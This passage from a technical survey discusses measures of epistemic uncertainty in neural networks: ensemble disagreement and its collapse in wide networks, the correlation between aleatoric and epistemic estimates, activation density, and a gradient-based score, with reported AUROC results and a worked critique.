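Activation scores are at best stand-ins for disagreement between models, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. But disagreement has problems of its own.

Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, shows how disagreement can vanish even though the networks have learned nothing new. Suppose half of all trained networks classify an unfamiliar image as a cat and half as a dog, each with complete confidence. Two networks picked at random will often disagree. But if the networks are averaged in groups of 1,000, every group gives close to 50% cat and 50% dog. Because the groups agree, the entropy formula counts almost all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even though the networks within each group still disagree.

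Kirsch demonstrated this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, their disagreement about images of house numbers fell sharply and became a somewhat less reliable way to detect those images.

He suspects that a wide network behaves like such a group because its layers average over many units. In one test, he trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and made the networks up to 128 times wider. These are the results for clothing images:

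| | Original width | 128 times wider |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on digits | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Average disagreement on clothing | 0.228 | 0.110 |
| AUROC of disagreement, clothing against digits | 0.824 | 0.848 |

Disagreement fell by half, although none of the networks had seen any clothing. It still separated clothing from digits slightly better than before, which is possible because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. A score can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs well even when its size is a poor measure of how much the model doesn't know. Kirsch notes that an earlier study of similar networks trained on CIFAR-10 found that detection got much worse as the networks grew.

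If wide networks contain many smaller ones, it may be possible to extract them. Kirsch took a single network 64 times the original width and learned ten masks, each of which kept part of its weights. The ten masked networks had an average disagreement of 0.086 on clothing, compared with 0.114 for an ensemble of ten separately trained networks of that width. But the entropy of their average prediction was slightly worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the unmasked network, with an AUROC of 0.838 compared with 0.843.

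Kirsch also tried a version that needs no training. Many pretrained image networks average the last layer over image positions before making a prediction. Skipping that step gives a separate prediction for each part of the image, and the disagreement between these predictions can serve as an uncertainty score. The results were mixed. The predictions may also disagree because the parts show different things, which doesn't indicate missing knowledge. Kirsch cautions that none of this proves his explanation for the collapse.

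### Two uncertainties that rise and fall together

Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts is useful only if the two parts behave differently. Mucsányi and colleagues checked whether they do for 12 methods that produce a range of predictions, including ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for every method and close to 1 for some.

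Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet, so a model has less training data for them. Mucsányi and colleagues used a different way of splitting the uncertainty and found that this effect accounted for a correlation of at most 0.45. Any correlation beyond that comes from the formulas or the models.

Mucsányi and colleagues measured true ambiguity by how much human annotators disagreed about each image. Most methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with this disagreement, but the Mahalanobis distance had almost none. The distance also had a correlation of only 0.15 with the uncertainty of an ordinary network. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore suggest pairing a distance for epistemic uncertainty with a separate score for aleatoric uncertainty.

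The distance's lack of correlation with ambiguity is the best evidence for an epistemic reading of activation scores, but it is incomplete, because a random number would also be uncorrelated with ambiguity. The distance did detect corrupted images, but only after training on similar ones, and it came last among the 18 methods at predicting which ordinary images the network would get wrong.

The text experiments by Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest that density can also fail to reflect knowledge the model has. In one set of sentence pairs, the odd version was grammatical but implausible, as in "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime", where the ordinary version has "defendants". RoBERTa gave the ordinary word a higher probability in 94% of pairs, but the density of its activations identified the odd sentence in only 49%, no better than guessing.

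### Gradients of a single model

Wang and Ji reject the idea that epistemic uncertainty requires several models. They measure how strongly a frozen network's prediction would change if its weights changed slightly. Their reasoning is that a familiar input needs no further adjustment of the weights, while an unfamiliar one would need a large adjustment. The basic score is the expected length of the gradient,

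$$U(x) = \sum_c p_c \left\lVert \frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial \theta} \right\rVert,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. Their full method changes how the classes count, gives more weight to deeper layers, and averages the gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input.

They support this with a proof that, given unlimited training data and a flexible enough network, the gradient of the output is zero for familiar inputs. But the claim fails for a model with one weight $\theta$ that predicts heads with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. After unlimited flips of a fair coin, the best weight is 0 and the prediction is 50%, but the gradient of that probability is still 0.25. The score $U$ is 0.5, compared with only 0.02 for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. More flips would not improve either prediction, so the difference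 in scores is purely aleatoric.

The last layer shows how this score relates to hidden activations. If the logits are $Wz$, the gradient of $\log p_c$ with respect to $W$ has the length

$$\lVert e_c - p \rVert \cdot \lVert z \rVert,$$

where $e_c$ has a 1 for class $c$ and 0 for the others. The first factor measures how far the prediction is from certainty, and the second is the overall size of the activations. Which neurons are active matters only through the prediction. In the toy classifier, $U$ for this layer is 0.059 for the typical cat and 0.007 for the first airplane. The airplane has larger activations, but the network is so confident about it that the score is lower. Gradients from earlier layers may correct this in a real network.

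Wang and Ji's gradient-based method detected images of house numbers given to a network trained on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.889 for softmax entropy. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the scores were 0.881 and 0.534. The main comparison did not include a distance or density computed from activations, so it doesn't show whether gradients detect more than those measures do. Gradients ranked a network's answers by reliability about as well as entropy did, with average scores of 0.904 and 0.902 on a scale where 1 is best.

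Wang and Ji also tested epistemic uncertainty more directly. Since more data should reduce it, the images with the highest scores should be the most useful to label and train on next. They started with small training sets and added the highest-scoring images in ten rounds. Averaged over the rounds and four datasets, accuracy was 48.8% when gradient scores were used to choose the images, 47.7% with the best alternative and 46.0% with entropy. The differences are small, and without a result for randomly chosen images, we can't tell whether any of the scores helped.
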